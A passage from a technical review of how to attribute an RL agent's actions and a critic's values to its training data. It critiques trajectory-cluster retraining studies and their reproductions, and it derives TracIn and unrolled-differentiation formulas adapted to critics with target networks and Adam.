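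5. In the state to be explained, compare each new agent's action with the original one. Keep the agents whose action is furthest from it. Among these, pick the agent whose dataset embedding is closest to that of the full dataset. The cluster missing from its data is the explanation.

Averaging keeps long trajectories from producing larger values than short ones, and summing makes the result independent of the order of the trajectories. With X-means, the analyst doesn't have to guess how many behaviours the data contain. Deshmukh and colleagues chose sequence models because they expected them to capture the policy and the environment better than the raw states and rewards used in earlier work. Step 5 uses the distance between datasets to measure the size of a change, because the aim is to find the smallest change to the data that changes the action.

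Grouping by similarity also helps with redundant data. Similar trajectories are the most likely to substitute for each other, as the two copies of transition b did in the previous section, so it makes sense to remove them together. This only works if the encoder puts them in the same cluster.

The training runs are a one-off expense. After that, explaining another decision takes one forward pass through each agent.

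### Why retraining needs no formula for bootstrapped targets

Each new agent computes its targets from its own critic, so removing a cluster affects the values of earlier states just as if the data had never existed. If the three-state chain's log lacks transition c, the new critic learns V(s₃) = 0 from d. That 0 enters the target for s₂, and the resulting V(s₂) enters the target for s₁. The frozen-target formula instead keeps all the original critic's targets.

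Retraining also works where the fixed-point formula fails. It detects the importance of transitions a and b, whose TD errors are zero. It allows the best action to change and the actor to adapt, and it doesn't require the critic to reach a fixed point.

However, a retrained critic can differ from the original because of random variation in training, not just because of the missing data. The removal may also leave some states or actions with no data, so the new critic has to guess their values. Abolfazli, Anand and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning with Curriculum Learning-Based Trajectory Valuation*, describe this as extrapolation error, in which offline critics tend to predict unrealistic values for actions missing from the dataset and TD updates pass these values on to other states. Both problems matter for the published results.

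### What the experiments found

Deshmukh and colleagues tested the method mainly on a small grid-world, the Atari game Seaquest and a simulated running robot. The grid-world gives a reward of +1 for reaching a goal, −1 for falling into lava and −0.1 for every other move. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must fight enemies and refill its oxygen.

| | Grid-world | Seaquest | HalfCheetah |
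|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories | 60 | 717 | 1,000 |
| Unit they clustered | whole trajectory | 30 steps | 25 steps |
| Sequence model | LSTM (a recurrent network) | decision transformer | trajectory transformer |
| Learning algorithm | model-based offline learning | Discrete SAC | SAC |
| Clusters | 10 | 8 | 10 |

SAC and its discrete version are actor-critic algorithms with bootstrapped critics, so Seaquest and HalfCheetah are the relevant tests for this topic.

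The clusters often matched recognisable behaviours, such as falling into lava, filling up with oxygen or taking long strides. The method attributed one move in the grid, going right from cell (1,1), partly to trajectories that never came near that cell, as one would expect if values propagate over long distances.

The researchers measured the new agents by their critics' average estimate for the initial state, by how often their actions differed from the original agent's, and by how much the original critic's value for the new action differed from its value for the old one. They also counted how often the method blamed each cluster. The first and last of these measures give very different pictures:

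| | Grid-world | Seaquest | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial value with all data | 0.306 | 86.0 | 131.5 |
| Initial value without the most-blamed cluster | 0.305 | 87.3 | 135.7 |
| Share of decisions blamed on that cluster | 50% | 31% | 20% |
| Lowest initial value after removing any cluster | 0.286 | 3.0 | 83.6 |
| Share of decisions blamed on that cluster | 38% | 3% | 16% |

In Seaquest, the cluster whose removal eliminated almost all the estimated value received 3% of the attribution. Removing either of the two clusters with the most attribution raised the value. Deshmukh and colleagues write that the original agent's value matches or exceeds those of the new agents in all three environments, but their figures show that the new agent's value was higher for two of the eight clusters in Seaquest and three of the ten in HalfCheetah.

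A mismatch between blame and value is not an error in itself, because explaining an action is different from explaining a value. A more serious problem with the Seaquest attributions is that the new agents chose a different action from the original in 90% to 94% of states, whichever cluster was missing. Seaquest has 18 actions, so two agents picking at random would disagree 94% of the time. The original critic valued the initial state at 86 but rated the old and new actions only about 1.6 apart on average. Many of these decisions were probably near ties that any retraining would have changed.

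When almost every removal changes the action, the data distance in step 5 strongly influences which cluster gets the blame. In Seaquest, the rank correlation between a cluster's data distance and its share of the blame is −0.92. Deshmukh and colleagues repeated the analysis with Discrete BCQ, an offline algorithm that avoids actions rare in the data, and took the similar pattern of blame as a sign that the method is reliable. The correlation is −0.92 there too. But the data distance depends only on the trajectories and the encoder, so it is the same for both algorithms and would produce similar patterns whether or not the method is reliable. The two tables also give the same disagreement rates to four decimal places for all eight clusters, which is implausible for separately trained agents and suggests that one table reuses a column from the other.

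In the grid-world, removing the cluster of falls into lava changed the action in 14% of states, as many as any other removal. The method never attributed a decision to that cluster, because the cluster's data distance was about 350 times that of the cluster with the most attributions. An analyst who wants the smallest influential set could count the transitions in each cluster instead.

### The human study

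Ten people who knew the grid-world well took part in two tasks. In the first, they chose the trajectory they thought best explained an action, and 70% of the time they picked one that the method had attributed the action to. In the second, they marked all the trajectories they thought were relevant. Nine marked one of the two attributed trajectories, but they considered the other about as relevant as a random one.

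Deshmukh and colleagues conclude that people misjudge what influenced the agent about 30% of the time, and that this shows the need for attribution tools. Their conclusion assumes that the method is right whenever people disagree with it. If agreement counts as support for the method and disagreement as human error, no result of the study could count against the method.

The participants also judged single trajectories, which the method never tests. Retraining identifies a cluster, and the software then shows the three trajectories from that cluster whose context best matches the state and action. Any of these three could be irrelevant to the decision.

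### Two reproductions

Two groups repeated the study in 2024. Only the grid-world code was available, so both had to write the rest themselves.

Sadek, Nulli and colleagues (2024), in *'Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories': A Reproducibility Study*, largely matched the grid-world results. Their initial value was 0.307 with all the data and 0.287 without the most-attributed cluster. They also reported the spread across random seeds, which the original tables lack. Their Seaquest numbers differed from the original. In Q\*Bert, an Atari game that the original study did not include, their results contradicted the claim that training on less data lowers the initial value. Their own human study, with 20 people, did not support the claim that people recognise the attributed trajectories.

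The Q\*Bert result is stronger evidence against that claim than against the attribution method. Removing data does not always lower a value. In the chain, for example, deleting d doubles V(s₁).

Feng, Bot and colleagues (2024) were more positive in *Reproducibility Study of "Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories"*. They reproduced the three main environments, tried another way of clustering, ranked the trajectories within each cluster, and concluded that the method is effective. But their larger human study suggested that people find the explanations harder to interpret in more complex environments.

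Both studies therefore find the human evidence weak, and they differ mostly on how closely the numbers match. Reproducing the numbers would show that the procedure gives similar output in someone else's code, but not that the clusters it identifies caused the decisions.

### Estimated values, seeds and controls

All these comparisons use the critic's own estimate of the initial value, which may be wrong. On the same Seaquest data, the original agent's initial value was 86.0 with Discrete SAC and 1.39 with Discrete BCQ. Unless the two runs scaled rewards differently, at least one of these estimates was far off.

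A critic can also become more optimistic because its retraining data leaves out examples of bad outcomes. The most-blamed Seaquest cluster contains scenes in which the submarine blows up. Without them, the critic may have underestimated the danger, which would explain why its value estimate rose from 86.0 to 87.3. Running the new agent in the game would show whether it actually performs better. This is easy with a simulator but impossible with a hospital dataset.

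In the grid-world, eight of the ten removals changed the initial value by less than 0.5%. Differences this small could come from the random seed, even though all the agents started from the same weights, because removing data also changes the batches that follow. Picking the largest effect makes a false attribution more likely. If no cluster mattered and the retrained values varied only by chance, the lowest of ten would still be about 1.5 standard deviations below the average, and an analyst would wrongly attribute that drop to the removed cluster. Averaging over several seeds reduces the noise but requires more training runs.

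The experiments also lack a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen segments. If random removals change the action or value as much as removing a cluster does, the cluster's behaviour does not explain the change. Irfan and colleagues ran a control of this kind for their driving agent. For each of the 47 decisions they explained, they found a small group of bad experiences that changed the agent's choice when they removed either the experiences or their penalties. Removing the same number of other bad experiences never changed the choice, as expected for an agent that stores its values in a table. In a harder test, they removed ordinary experiences of the rejected action in the same state, which changed the choice in 6 of the 26 decisions that had such experiences. The bad experiences were therefore not always the only ones that mattered.

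They also checked whether the explained decisions mattered for the drive. A version of the agent without the bad experiences, or without their penalties, drove up to the decision, and then the original agent took over. The original agent reached the goal in 3 of 9 cases, but in none without the experiences that explained the decision. In the other six cases, it took over too late to avoid leaving the road.

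### From an action to a value

An action depends only on which option has the highest value, so it can flip after a tiny change in value or stay the same after a large one. Suppose 100 records leave s₃ in the chain, half with reward 1 and half with reward 0, and s₁ has an exit with reward 0.404:

| Removed from the log | V(s₁) | Action in s₁ |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.405 | continue along the chain |
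| one rewarded record | 0.404 | exit |
| all 50 unrewarded records | 0.81 | continue along the chain |

An attribution of the action blames the one rewarded record and ignores the other fifty. For the value it is the other way round.

Steps 1, 2 and 4 work equally well for a value. Only the last step has to change. For each cluster j, the analyst trains several critics without it and several on all the data, and computes

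Δⱼ(s) = average of V₋ⱼ(s) − average of V(s)

where each average runs over the random seeds. The data distance is no longer necessary, because the result is a signed effect for every cluster and not a single winner. Reporting the number of transitions in each cluster alongside its effect lets the reader see whether a cluster matters because of its size.

The analyst must also decide whether to let the policy change. If the whole agent retrains, Δⱼ(s) combines the critic's response to the missing data with the effect of the new policy. To isolate the critic's response, one can fix the policy and retrain only the critic, for example with FQE. In the table's second row, deleting one rewarded record lowers the value of continuing along the chain to 0.401, and the agent avoids most of this loss by taking the exit.

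Removing trajectories can also leave no records of the action that the policy would take in some state. The estimated value of that state is then a guess, which affects the estimates for any states that lead to it. Checking the remaining data for similar records, as in the audit of off-policy estimates, would show which effects to distrust.

For m clusters and k seeds, this method takes (m + 1)k training runs, plus k for each random control. With 8 clusters, 5 seeds and 3 controls, the total is 60 runs. This is feasible for a small network but not for one that takes weeks to train.

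### Shorter segments

In a single grid-world trajectory, the agent may explore, walk around the lava and reach the goal. The effect of removing the whole trajectory doesn't show which of these parts mattered. Rishav and colleagues built their method to separate them.

The method trains one network to compress the recent states and actions at each step into one of a fixed set of codes, and a second network to predict the following states from the codes. The set has 16 codes for a small grid and 128 for Seaquest and HalfCheetah. The codes become the nodes of a graph, and the link between two codes depends on how often one follows the other and how similar they are. Cutting the graph into parts that are weakly connected to each other gives the behaviours. The link formula in the paper adds the squared distance between codes, which would link dissimilar codes more strongly. Since the stated aim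 is to group similar codes, a reimplementation should use a quantity that falls with distance.

The method found 10 behaviours in HalfCheetah, 12 in the grid and 10 in Seaquest. Some are specific, such as crossing lava, moving left or filling oxygen. Others have vague labels such as "exploration variety" or "transition stage", which the researchers attribute to data from half-trained agents that still explored a lot. They also tuned the weight on code distance until the clusters made sense to people, so their interpretability is not independent evidence for the method.

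For each behaviour, Rishav and colleagues train a model to imitate only the segments in that behaviour's cluster, then attribute an action to the behaviour whose model comes closest to predicting it. They do not remove any data or retrain any model. They report that the attributions aligned well with the agent's decisions, but they support this mostly with examples.

This measures resemblance, but the data behind a decision may not resemble it. Irfan and colleagues examined the experiences that explained their agent's choices. In 29 of 46 cases, these were earlier attempts at the other action in the same state, which had ended badly. In another 15, they came from the state the other action led to. Similarly, if a car brakes because it once drove straight off the road, the decision would match the "braking" cluster, but the record responsible would be in the cluster for driving straight.

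The segments are still useful as units to remove. An analyst could find them with Rishav and colleagues' method, delete one behaviour at a time and retrain. One-step TD can learn from the remaining transitions because each includes its own reward and next state. With Monte Carlo or n-step targets, cutting a trajectory would invalidate the targets of earlier steps.

### Agents with several objectives

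In *TREX*, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) apply cluster removal to agents that balance two objectives, such as a robot's speed and energy use, according to weights set by the user. They aim to identify which behaviours shift the balance towards either objective.

Their data come from the agent itself. For each setting of the weights, they run a trained expert for 25 episodes, cut the episodes into 20-step segments and cluster the segments. They then train a small copy of the agent on all the segments, and further copies that each leave out one cluster. They measure the returns each copy earns in the simulator, which avoids using a critic's estimates to evaluate that same critic. A cluster scores high if removing it moves the two returns in opposite directions.

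The clearest result came from HalfCheetah with equal weights:

| Training data for the copy | Speed return | Energy return |
|---|---|---|
| all segments | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| without cluster 0 | 2,387 | 1,813 |
| without cluster 2 | 1,273 | 2,360 |

The videos fit these numbers. The robot takes small, slow hops in cluster 0 and long strides in cluster 2, so removing cluster 0 makes the copy faster and removing cluster 2 makes it slower. (The paper's discussion reverses the effect of cluster 0, but its table and videos agree with each other.) In the Ant task, the two objectives are the distances travelled in two directions, and removing a cluster of fast diagonal runs lowered both returns by about 13%.

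Other results were less clear. In HalfCheetah, with weights of 0.75 for speed and 0.25 for energy, no removal changed either return by more than 5%. In Swimmer, with a weight of 0.25 on the first objective, the copy trained on all the data earned 36% more on that objective than the expert did, a larger difference than the 5% to 28% changes caused by removing clusters.

The scores are not comparable between robots, either. The formula multiplies each change by the user's weight, but the HalfCheetah scores omit the weights, while the Ant and Swimmer scores include them. With the weights, the top HalfCheetah score would be 0.24 instead of 0.49, below the top scores for Ant (0.42) and Swimmer (0.36).

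*TREX* provides indirect evidence about learned critics. Its copies are decision transformers, which predict actions from past sequences and learn no bootstrapped values. The removed data are also the expert's own behaviour, so the results show which behaviours a copy needs to act like the expert, but not which training records made the expert behave as it does.

### Predicting the effect of a removal

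Removing one cluster at a time misses interactions between clusters. In the chain, if two clusters each contain a copy of b, neither seems to matter. Testing all pairs of 10 clusters would take another 45 training runs, and testing larger groups would take many more.

Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, instead fit a model that predicts an agent's performance from the subset of trajectories in its training data. They use kernel ridge regression, which bases its prediction for a new subset on the results for similar subsets. Unlike a linear model, it can represent trajectories that help only in combination or cancel each other out. The rank correlation between its scores and leave-one-out effects was 50% higher than for existing methods, and selecting trajectories by these scores gave 27% more reward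 than selecting them with other attribution methods. Leave-one-out effects measure the removal of one trajectory at a time, so the first comparison does not test whether the model captures interactions.

Other methods learn a value for each trajectory without measuring its effect on a particular agent. Abolfazli and colleagues consider a large dataset from mostly poor policies and a small one from the target environment. They train classifiers to recognise which dataset a transition came from, then use the classifiers to train a network that scores each transition by how well its dynamics fit the small dataset. The agent then learns from the trajectories with the best scores. On four simulated robots, this improved the policies learned by two standard offline algorithms.

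Such scores help choose training data, but they can't explain a critic's value. The scoring network's only inputs are the state, the action and the next state, so a transition with the decisive reward gets the same score as an otherwise identical one with reward 0.

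## Tracing gradients through a critic's training

Retraining without a cluster of trajectories takes one full run per cluster and gives no score for a single transition. Gradient tracing needs only the original run, and estimates from the critic's updates how the final value would differ without some of them. TracIn is the simplest such method, but on a critic its scores often fail to trace a value back to the rewards it came from.

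### TracIn on a critic

When a TD learner updates on transition i in a batch of size b, the transition moves the parameters by (η/b)δᵢ∇V(sᵢ; θ). TracIn takes the dot product of each such movement with the gradient of the output, here ∇V(s; θ), and adds these up over training:

TracIn(i, s) = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) δᵢ ∇V(s; θₜ) · ∇V(sᵢ; θₜ)

δᵢ is the critic's TD error at step t. The dot product measures how much an update at sᵢ also moves the estimate at s. With this sign convention, a positive score means the transition pushed V(s) up.

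In the three-state chain, the critic is a table, so the gradients at two different states have a dot product of 0. Only transition a starts in s₁. If the table starts at zero, TracIn therefore attributes the whole value of 0.405 to a and none of it to b, c or d, even though c has the only nonzero reward in the log.

TracIn scores measure how much each update moved the critic's output. Pruthi and colleagues prove that, in the idealised version of their method, the scores of all training items add up to the total change in the output, which for a critic is the final V(s) minus its initial value. An engineer who sees a value jump between two checkpoints can use the scores to find the updates responsible. The scores don't show where the value came from, because TracIn takes each bootstrapped target as given. Every update to V(s₁) used a discounted V(s₂) in its target, and the score does not trace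 V(s₂) back to the updates that produced it.

TracIn scores can also grow without limit. Suppose every training step sums the updates from all four transitions, with a step size of 0.1. Once V(s₃) has settled at 0.5, each step still includes a push of 0.05 up from c and 0.05 down from d. TracIn adds up all these pushes, so the scores for V(s₃) are 10.25 for c and −9.75 for d after 200 steps, and 20.25 and −19.75 after 400. The two scores add up to 0.5 in both cases, but their size depends mainly on the length of training. The fixed-point influences are 0.25 for c and −0.25 for d.

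### Shared features

A neural network rarely gives two states gradients with a dot product of exactly 0, so on a deep critic c would get some score for V(s₁). That score can be worse than zero. Replace the table with a linear critic whose features are (1, 0, 0) for s₁, (0, 1, 0) for s₂ and (−0.5, 0, 1) for s₃. These vectors are linearly independent, so the critic learns the same values as the table, and the fixed-point influences are the same too. After 200 steps, the scores for V(s₁) are:

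| Transition | TracIn, table | TracIn, shared features | Fixed-point influence, both critics |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.405 | 0.76 | 0 |
| b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c | 0 | −5.18 | 0.2025 |
| d | 0 | 4.82 | −0.2025 |

With shared features, the rewarded transition c appears to be the main thing holding V(s₁) down. Each update on c did lower V(s₁), because the two states' feature vectors point in partly opposite directions, but later updates on a corrected this. The score of c would be positive if the −0.5 were +0.5, since its sign depends on how the critic represents the two states and not on c's reward.

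Deep critics have a built-in version of this effect because their output layer usually has a bias, a constant added to every value. The gradient of the value with respect to this bias is 1 at every state, so the bias adds 1 to every dot product. Every transition with a positive TD error increases the bias, which raises the value of every state. A nonzero TracIn score on a deep critic is therefore weak evidence that value propagated from one state to the other.

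Hu and colleagues applied TracIn to the policy updates of PPO, a widely used online algorithm, and found that the records that most harmed learning tended to have inaccurate advantage estimates, often with the wrong sign. The scores treat each advantage as a constant, so, as with fixed targets, they identify the records with bad estimates but not the earlier data that led to them.

### What later updates do to an earlier one

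Research on supervised learning offers a better starting point than TracIn. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) studies trajectory-specific leave-one-out, a quantity from earlier work by Hara and colleagues. It is the change in the output after removing an item from one training step and repeating all the later steps on the same batches. Removing the item shifts the parameters at that step, so every later step computes a slightly different gradient, and the shift itself changes as training continues.

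To first order, each later step k multiplies the shift by I − ηₖHₖ, where I is the identity matrix and Hₖ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. The estimated change in an output f is

(ηₜ/b) ∇f(θ_T)ᵀ (I − η_T₋₁H_T₋₁) … (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) ∇L(z, θₜ)

Researchers call this approach unrolled differentiation because it differentiates through the whole sequence of updates. TracIn leaves out all the matrices and uses the gradient of f at step t instead of at the final step. The matrices matter when later data resemble z. The curvature of those data then shrinks the shift that z caused, because the model would have learned much the same thing without z. Wang and colleagues give the example of an early text on quantum computing, which loses influence on a language model if many similar texts follow.

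They checked the estimate on a small digit classifier by removing images and retraining with everything else unchanged. The estimates had a high rank correlation with the true effects, whether the image was removed from only the last epoch or from every epoch. Influence functions correlated only weakly with the true effects. They also gave an image the same score in both tests, since they depend only on the final parameters.

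As Rege points out, the source of the later data stays the same, so this is a replay counterfactual and suits a critic trained on a fixed log.

### Adding the target network

A change in a critic's parameters affects later updates through both its predictions and its labels, whereas in supervised learning it affects them only through the predictions. Because the labels depend on the target network, an attribution formula for critics has to track both the critic's parameters θ and the target network's parameters θ̄.

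Give transition z the weight 1 + ε in every batch that contains it. Let Δ be the derivative of θ with respect to ε, and Δ̄ the derivative of θ̄. Both start at zero. Differentiating the TD update gives

Δₜ₊₁ = Δₜ − ηHₜΔₜ + ηγBₜΔ̄ₜ + (η/b)δ_z∇V(s_z)

with the two matrices

Hₜ = (1/b) Σ [∇Vᵢ∇Vᵢᵀ − δᵢ∇²Vᵢ] and Bₜ = (1/b) Σ ∇Vᵢ(∇V̄′ᵢ)ᵀ

Here ∇Vᵢ is the gradient at the transition's own state, and ∇V̄′ᵢ is the target network's gradient at the next state. The last term of the recursion is the direct effect of z and appears only on steps that use z. The Hₜ term is the curvature term from supervised learning. The Bₜ term has no counterpart in supervised learning, and it turns a change in the target network's value at s′ into a change in the critic's value at s.

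The rule for Δ̄ copies the rule for the target network:

- With hard copies, the learner sets θ̄ equal to θ every so many steps and leaves it alone in between. At each copy, Δ̄ becomes equal to Δ.
- With slow averaging, the learner sets θ̄ ← (1 − τ)θ̄ + τθ after every step, with a small τ. The same formula holds with Δ̄ and Δ in place of θ̄ and θ.
- Without a target network, Δ̄ equals Δ at every step.

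If training converges, Δ and Δ̄ become equal and stop changing, which gives the fixed-point formula (H − γB)Δ = (1/b)δ_z∇V(s_z). Without the Bₜ term, the recursion converges to the frozen-target influence instead.

The recursion is a derivation from the supervised formula by the chain rule, and there appears to be no published version for a critic. On the chain, one can work it through by hand. Suppose each step uses all four transitions, sums their updates and has a step size of 0.5. The influence of c on V(s₁) then develops as follows:

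| Steps | No target network | Slow averaging, τ = 0.5 | Hard copy every 4 steps | No Bₜ term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.152 | 0.063 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 0.199 | 0.173 | 0 | 0 |
| 12 | 0.202 | 0.199 | 0.178 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.202 | 0.202 | 0.200 | 0 |
| limit | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0.2025 | 0 |

All three kinds of target reach 0.2025. With hard copies, c does not affect V(s₁) until after the second copy, because the change must first pass through V(s₂). With slow averaging, each link in the chain adds a delay of roughly 1/τ steps, or 200 steps at the common setting of τ = 0.005.

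Influences change as a critic converges. After four steps without a target network, the influence of a on V(s₁) is also 0.152. The TD error of a is still positive, so extra weight on a speeds up learning. After eight steps the influence has fallen to 0.066, and it goes to zero as the critic converges. The effect of deleting a does not go to zero, so the recursion, like the fixed-point formula, misses the effect of deleting transitions that the critic fits exactly.

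Diverging critics cause less trouble for the recursion. In the earlier example with one copy of q for each p, the fixed-point formula described a fixed point that training never reaches, and the influence it gave had the wrong sign. The recursion describes the critic at the step where training stopped, so it gives a growing influence with the right sign. The matrices in the recursion also determine whether training is stable. *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods* (2023) bounds the eigenvalues of the TD update's Jacobian, including for nonlinear critics.

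### Which uses of a transition matter

A replay buffer may supply the same transition dozens of times, and each use can have a different effect. To first order, a transition's total influence is the sum over its uses. In the chain without a target network, after convergence, a single use of c has the following effects on the final values:

| Steps between the use of c and the end | V(s₃) | V(s₂) | V(s₁) |
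|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.113 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.056 | 0.051 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.028 | 0.051 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| all uses | 0.25 | 0.225 | 0.2025 |

The next update at s₃ completely erases the effect on V(s₃), but by then the effect has already passed to V(s₂). The most recent use of c has the most influence on nearby values and none on distant ones.

Wang and colleagues traced the influence of training batches on a supervised language model with 410 million parameters. Later batches had more influence than earlier ones, except during a short period at the start, when the model changed fast. By contrast, the best time to train a critic on a transition depends on how many bootstrapping steps separate the transition from the state in question.

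Deleting a record from the replay buffer would change which records the buffer returns in all later random draws. The recursion's counterfactual instead keeps the batches the same and removes only the record's own contribution.

### Asking for rewards instead of transitions

With a small change, the recursion can also trace the effect of editing a reward. Raising the reward of z by a small amount raises its TD error by the same amount, so the direct push becomes (η/b)∇V(s_z), without the factor δ_z. The rest of the recursion stays the same.

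At convergence on the chain, this version gives the reward sensitivities found earlier and so attributes the full 0.405 to c. It is therefore the one to use for tracing where a value came from. For a linear critic with a fixed policy, the result is exact at every step of training, and any remainder comes from the initial parameters. For a neural network, it is a first-order estimate.

### Running the recursion backwards

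Followed forwards, the recursion tracks one pair of vectors for every transition of interest. This is practical for ten transitions but not for a million. To score all transitions for one value V(s), it is better to start at the end of training. Let λ and μ be vectors of the same length as θ, and let τₜ be 1 on steps with a hard copy, 0 on other steps, or the averaging rate if the learner uses slow averaging. Start with λ = ∇V(s; θ_T) and μ = 0, and take the steps in reverse order:

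1. Reverse the target update: add τₜμ to λ, then multiply μ by 1 − τₜ.
2. For each transition i in the batch, add (η/b)δᵢ∇V(sᵢ) · λ to its score.
3. Add ηγBₜᵀλ to μ and subtract ηHₜλ from λ, using the old λ both times.

The program does not have to build either matrix. Automatic differentiation computes Hₜλ directly. For Bₜᵀλ, the program computes the dot products ∇Vᵢ · λ, uses them as weights on the target network's values at the next states, and takes the gradient of the weighted sum. Each step takes a few times as much computation as an ordinary update.

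TD implementations often wrap the target in a stop-gradient so that the software treats it as a constant. This also blocks the derivative with respect to θ̄, so differentiating through the update drops the Bₜ correction without raising an error. Writing the update out as (r + γV(s′; θ̄) − V(s; θ))∇V(s; θ) and differentiating that keeps the correction. In Q-learning, the gradient at the next state is taken for the action used in the target.

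The main difficulty is memory, because the backward pass needs the parameters from every step. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the largest model to which anyone had applied exact unrolling had 300,000 parameters. Many critics are smaller. One with two hidden layers of 256 units, 17 state variables and 6 action variables has about 72,000 parameters, which take up 0.29 megabytes. But critics often train for a million updates, and storing this critic's parameters after each update would take about 290 gigabytes.

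The standard remedy is to save the full training state, including the target network and the optimiser's variables, every 1,000 steps and recompute the steps in between when the backward pass reaches them. This takes a few gigabytes and one extra run of the critic's training. The rerun must use the same batches in the same order, so the learner has to log which transitions it drew.

### Cheaper approximations

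Each way of saving computation loses some part of the influence, and for critics the losses differ from those in supervised learning.

**Checkpoints.** A replay buffer violates TracIn's assumption that training uses each item once between checkpoints, so the learner should log how often it drew each transition and weight the scores accordingly. Each checkpoint must also include the target network, or the recomputed TD errors will be wrong. Pruthi and colleagues advise choosing checkpoints where the loss falls steadily. A critic's TD loss can rise while learning goes well, because larger values bring larger errors, so it makes more sense to choose checkpoints from periods when the value of interest changed.

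Truncating the backward pass to the last K steps saves memory and time. In the chain without a target network, a window of the last three steps captures all of c's influence on V(s₃) but only a quarter of its influence on V(s₁). With hard copies, a window misses all influence through bootstrapping if it contains fewer copies than there are links between the reward and the state. At one copy per 1,000 updates, tracing a reward 200 transitions away requires a window of about 200,000 updates.

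**Segments.** Bae and colleagues divide training into a few segments and assume that the average gradient and Hessian stay constant within each. Their method, SOURCE, used six checkpoints in their experiments and takes about six times as much computation as an influence function with the same Hessian approximation. For a direction in parameter space with curvature σ, a segment of K steps multiplies an item's average gradient by

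(1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ

In steep directions this is close to 1/σ, as in an influence function. In flat directions it is close to ηK, as in TracIn, which adds up the pushes. The scores for c and d run away because TracIn treats a direction as flat even after later updates have corrected it. Similarly, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, influence functions approximate the limit of unrolled differentiation.

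Adapting SOURCE to a critic without a target network would mean replacing the average Hessian with the average of ∇V(∇V − γ∇V′)ᵀ. This matrix is not symmetric, and with off-policy data its eigenvalues can have negative real parts. The fast factorisation that Bae and colleagues use would no longer apply, because it requires a symmetric matrix without negative eigenvalues. With a target network, hard copies are natural segment boundaries because the labels are fixed between copies.

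**Gauss–Newton matrices.** Wang and colleagues replace each Hessian with a sum of products of the items' loss gradients. This lets them work backwards through training and store one short vector per item, so that computing an item's influence on any output takes a single dot product. For the 410-million-parameter model trained on 1% of a large text collection, their method processed 668 items per second, compared with 42 for a fast influence-function method. Both needed about 170 gigabytes of disk space.

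This substitution suits the cross-entropy loss of classifiers and language models. With a critic's squared error, the loss gradient includes the TD error δ as a factor, so the outer product would be δ²∇V∇Vᵀ instead of ∇V∇Vᵀ. Transitions that the critic fits well would then seem to add almost no curvature. In the chain at convergence, a and b would add 0 and c and d would add 0.25 each, but all four should add 1. A version for critics should use value gradients, which removes the δ², and also store the next state's gradient. To follow a target network, the running matrix needs twice as many columns.

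**Frozen features.** The earlier workaround of freezing the last hidden layer's features leaves a small linear critic. In the example above, it has 257 parameters, and the features of a million transitions and their next states take about 2 gigabytes. Training this critic takes so little compute that the analyst can replay the logged batches without a given transition and measure the change in the value, with no need for derivatives. This also detects transitions such as a and b, which no first-order method finds at convergence. The earlier caveats about frozen features still apply.

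### Adam and accumulated error

All the formulas so far assume plain gradient descent, but most deep critics train with Adam, which keeps a running average of past gradients, called momentum, and divides each coordinate by the typical size of its recent gradients. TracIn misestimates the effects of both. With the usual momentum setting of 0.9, only about a tenth of a gradient takes effect in the step where it is computed, and the rest follows in later steps. *Correcting Momentum in Temporal Difference Learning* (2021) argues that these delayed gradients are "doubly stale" in a critic, because both the parameters and the bootstrapped targets have since changed. It proposes a correction that makes policy evaluation more sample-efficient.

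*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* measures how much the optimiser matters in supervised learning. It sorts errors into three sources: a formula that does not match the actual training procedure, the first-order approximation, and hardware effects such as rounding. The hardware effects were small. The largest mismatch came from using formulas for plain gradient descent on models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The paper derives a recursion for AdamW that tracks changes in the parameters and both of the optimiser's running averages, which takes three times the computation and working memory.

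To test it, the researchers removed single items from single steps, retrained, and compared the true effects with the estimates. Some of the rank correlations were:

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for AdamW | Formula for plain gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Small digit classifier | 10⁻⁵ | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.09 | 0.02 |
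| Convolutional digit classifier | 10⁻⁴ | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.83 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.34 | 0.20 |

Using the correct optimiser always improves the score but doesn't guarantee a usable one. The remaining error is mostly first-order and grows with the learning rate and the number of steps between the item's use and the end of training. Critics often train at learning rates between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, a range in which the digit classifiers' scores were poor after a single pass over a tenth of their dataset. A critic may also train for a million steps. Learning rates don't transfer exactly between problems, but these results give little reason to expect accurate scores for transitions that the critic last used early in training.

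For a critic, leaving out the target network is another mismatch between formula and training procedure, and combining the two corrections is straightforward. Only the change in the gradient needs a new formula:

Δg = HₜΔ − γBₜΔ̄ − (1/b)δ_z∇V(s_z)

The AdamW recursion then passes Δg through the optimiser's averages and into the parameters as before. It tracks four vectors instead of three.

A longer look-ahead window includes more of a training item's later effect but also more approximation error. In tests on selecting training data for a digit classifier, the best window was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 steps at 10⁻³ and 25 steps at 10⁻⁴. In a critic, the effect of a distant reward appears only after many target updates, so a window short enough to be accurate may miss its effect entirely. The paper also gives a formula that predicts, without any retraining, which scores are least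 accurate. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true errors on the two digit classifiers. An analyst could derive a similar formula for a critic, but it would have to include errors that propagate through the targets.

### Evidence on deep critics

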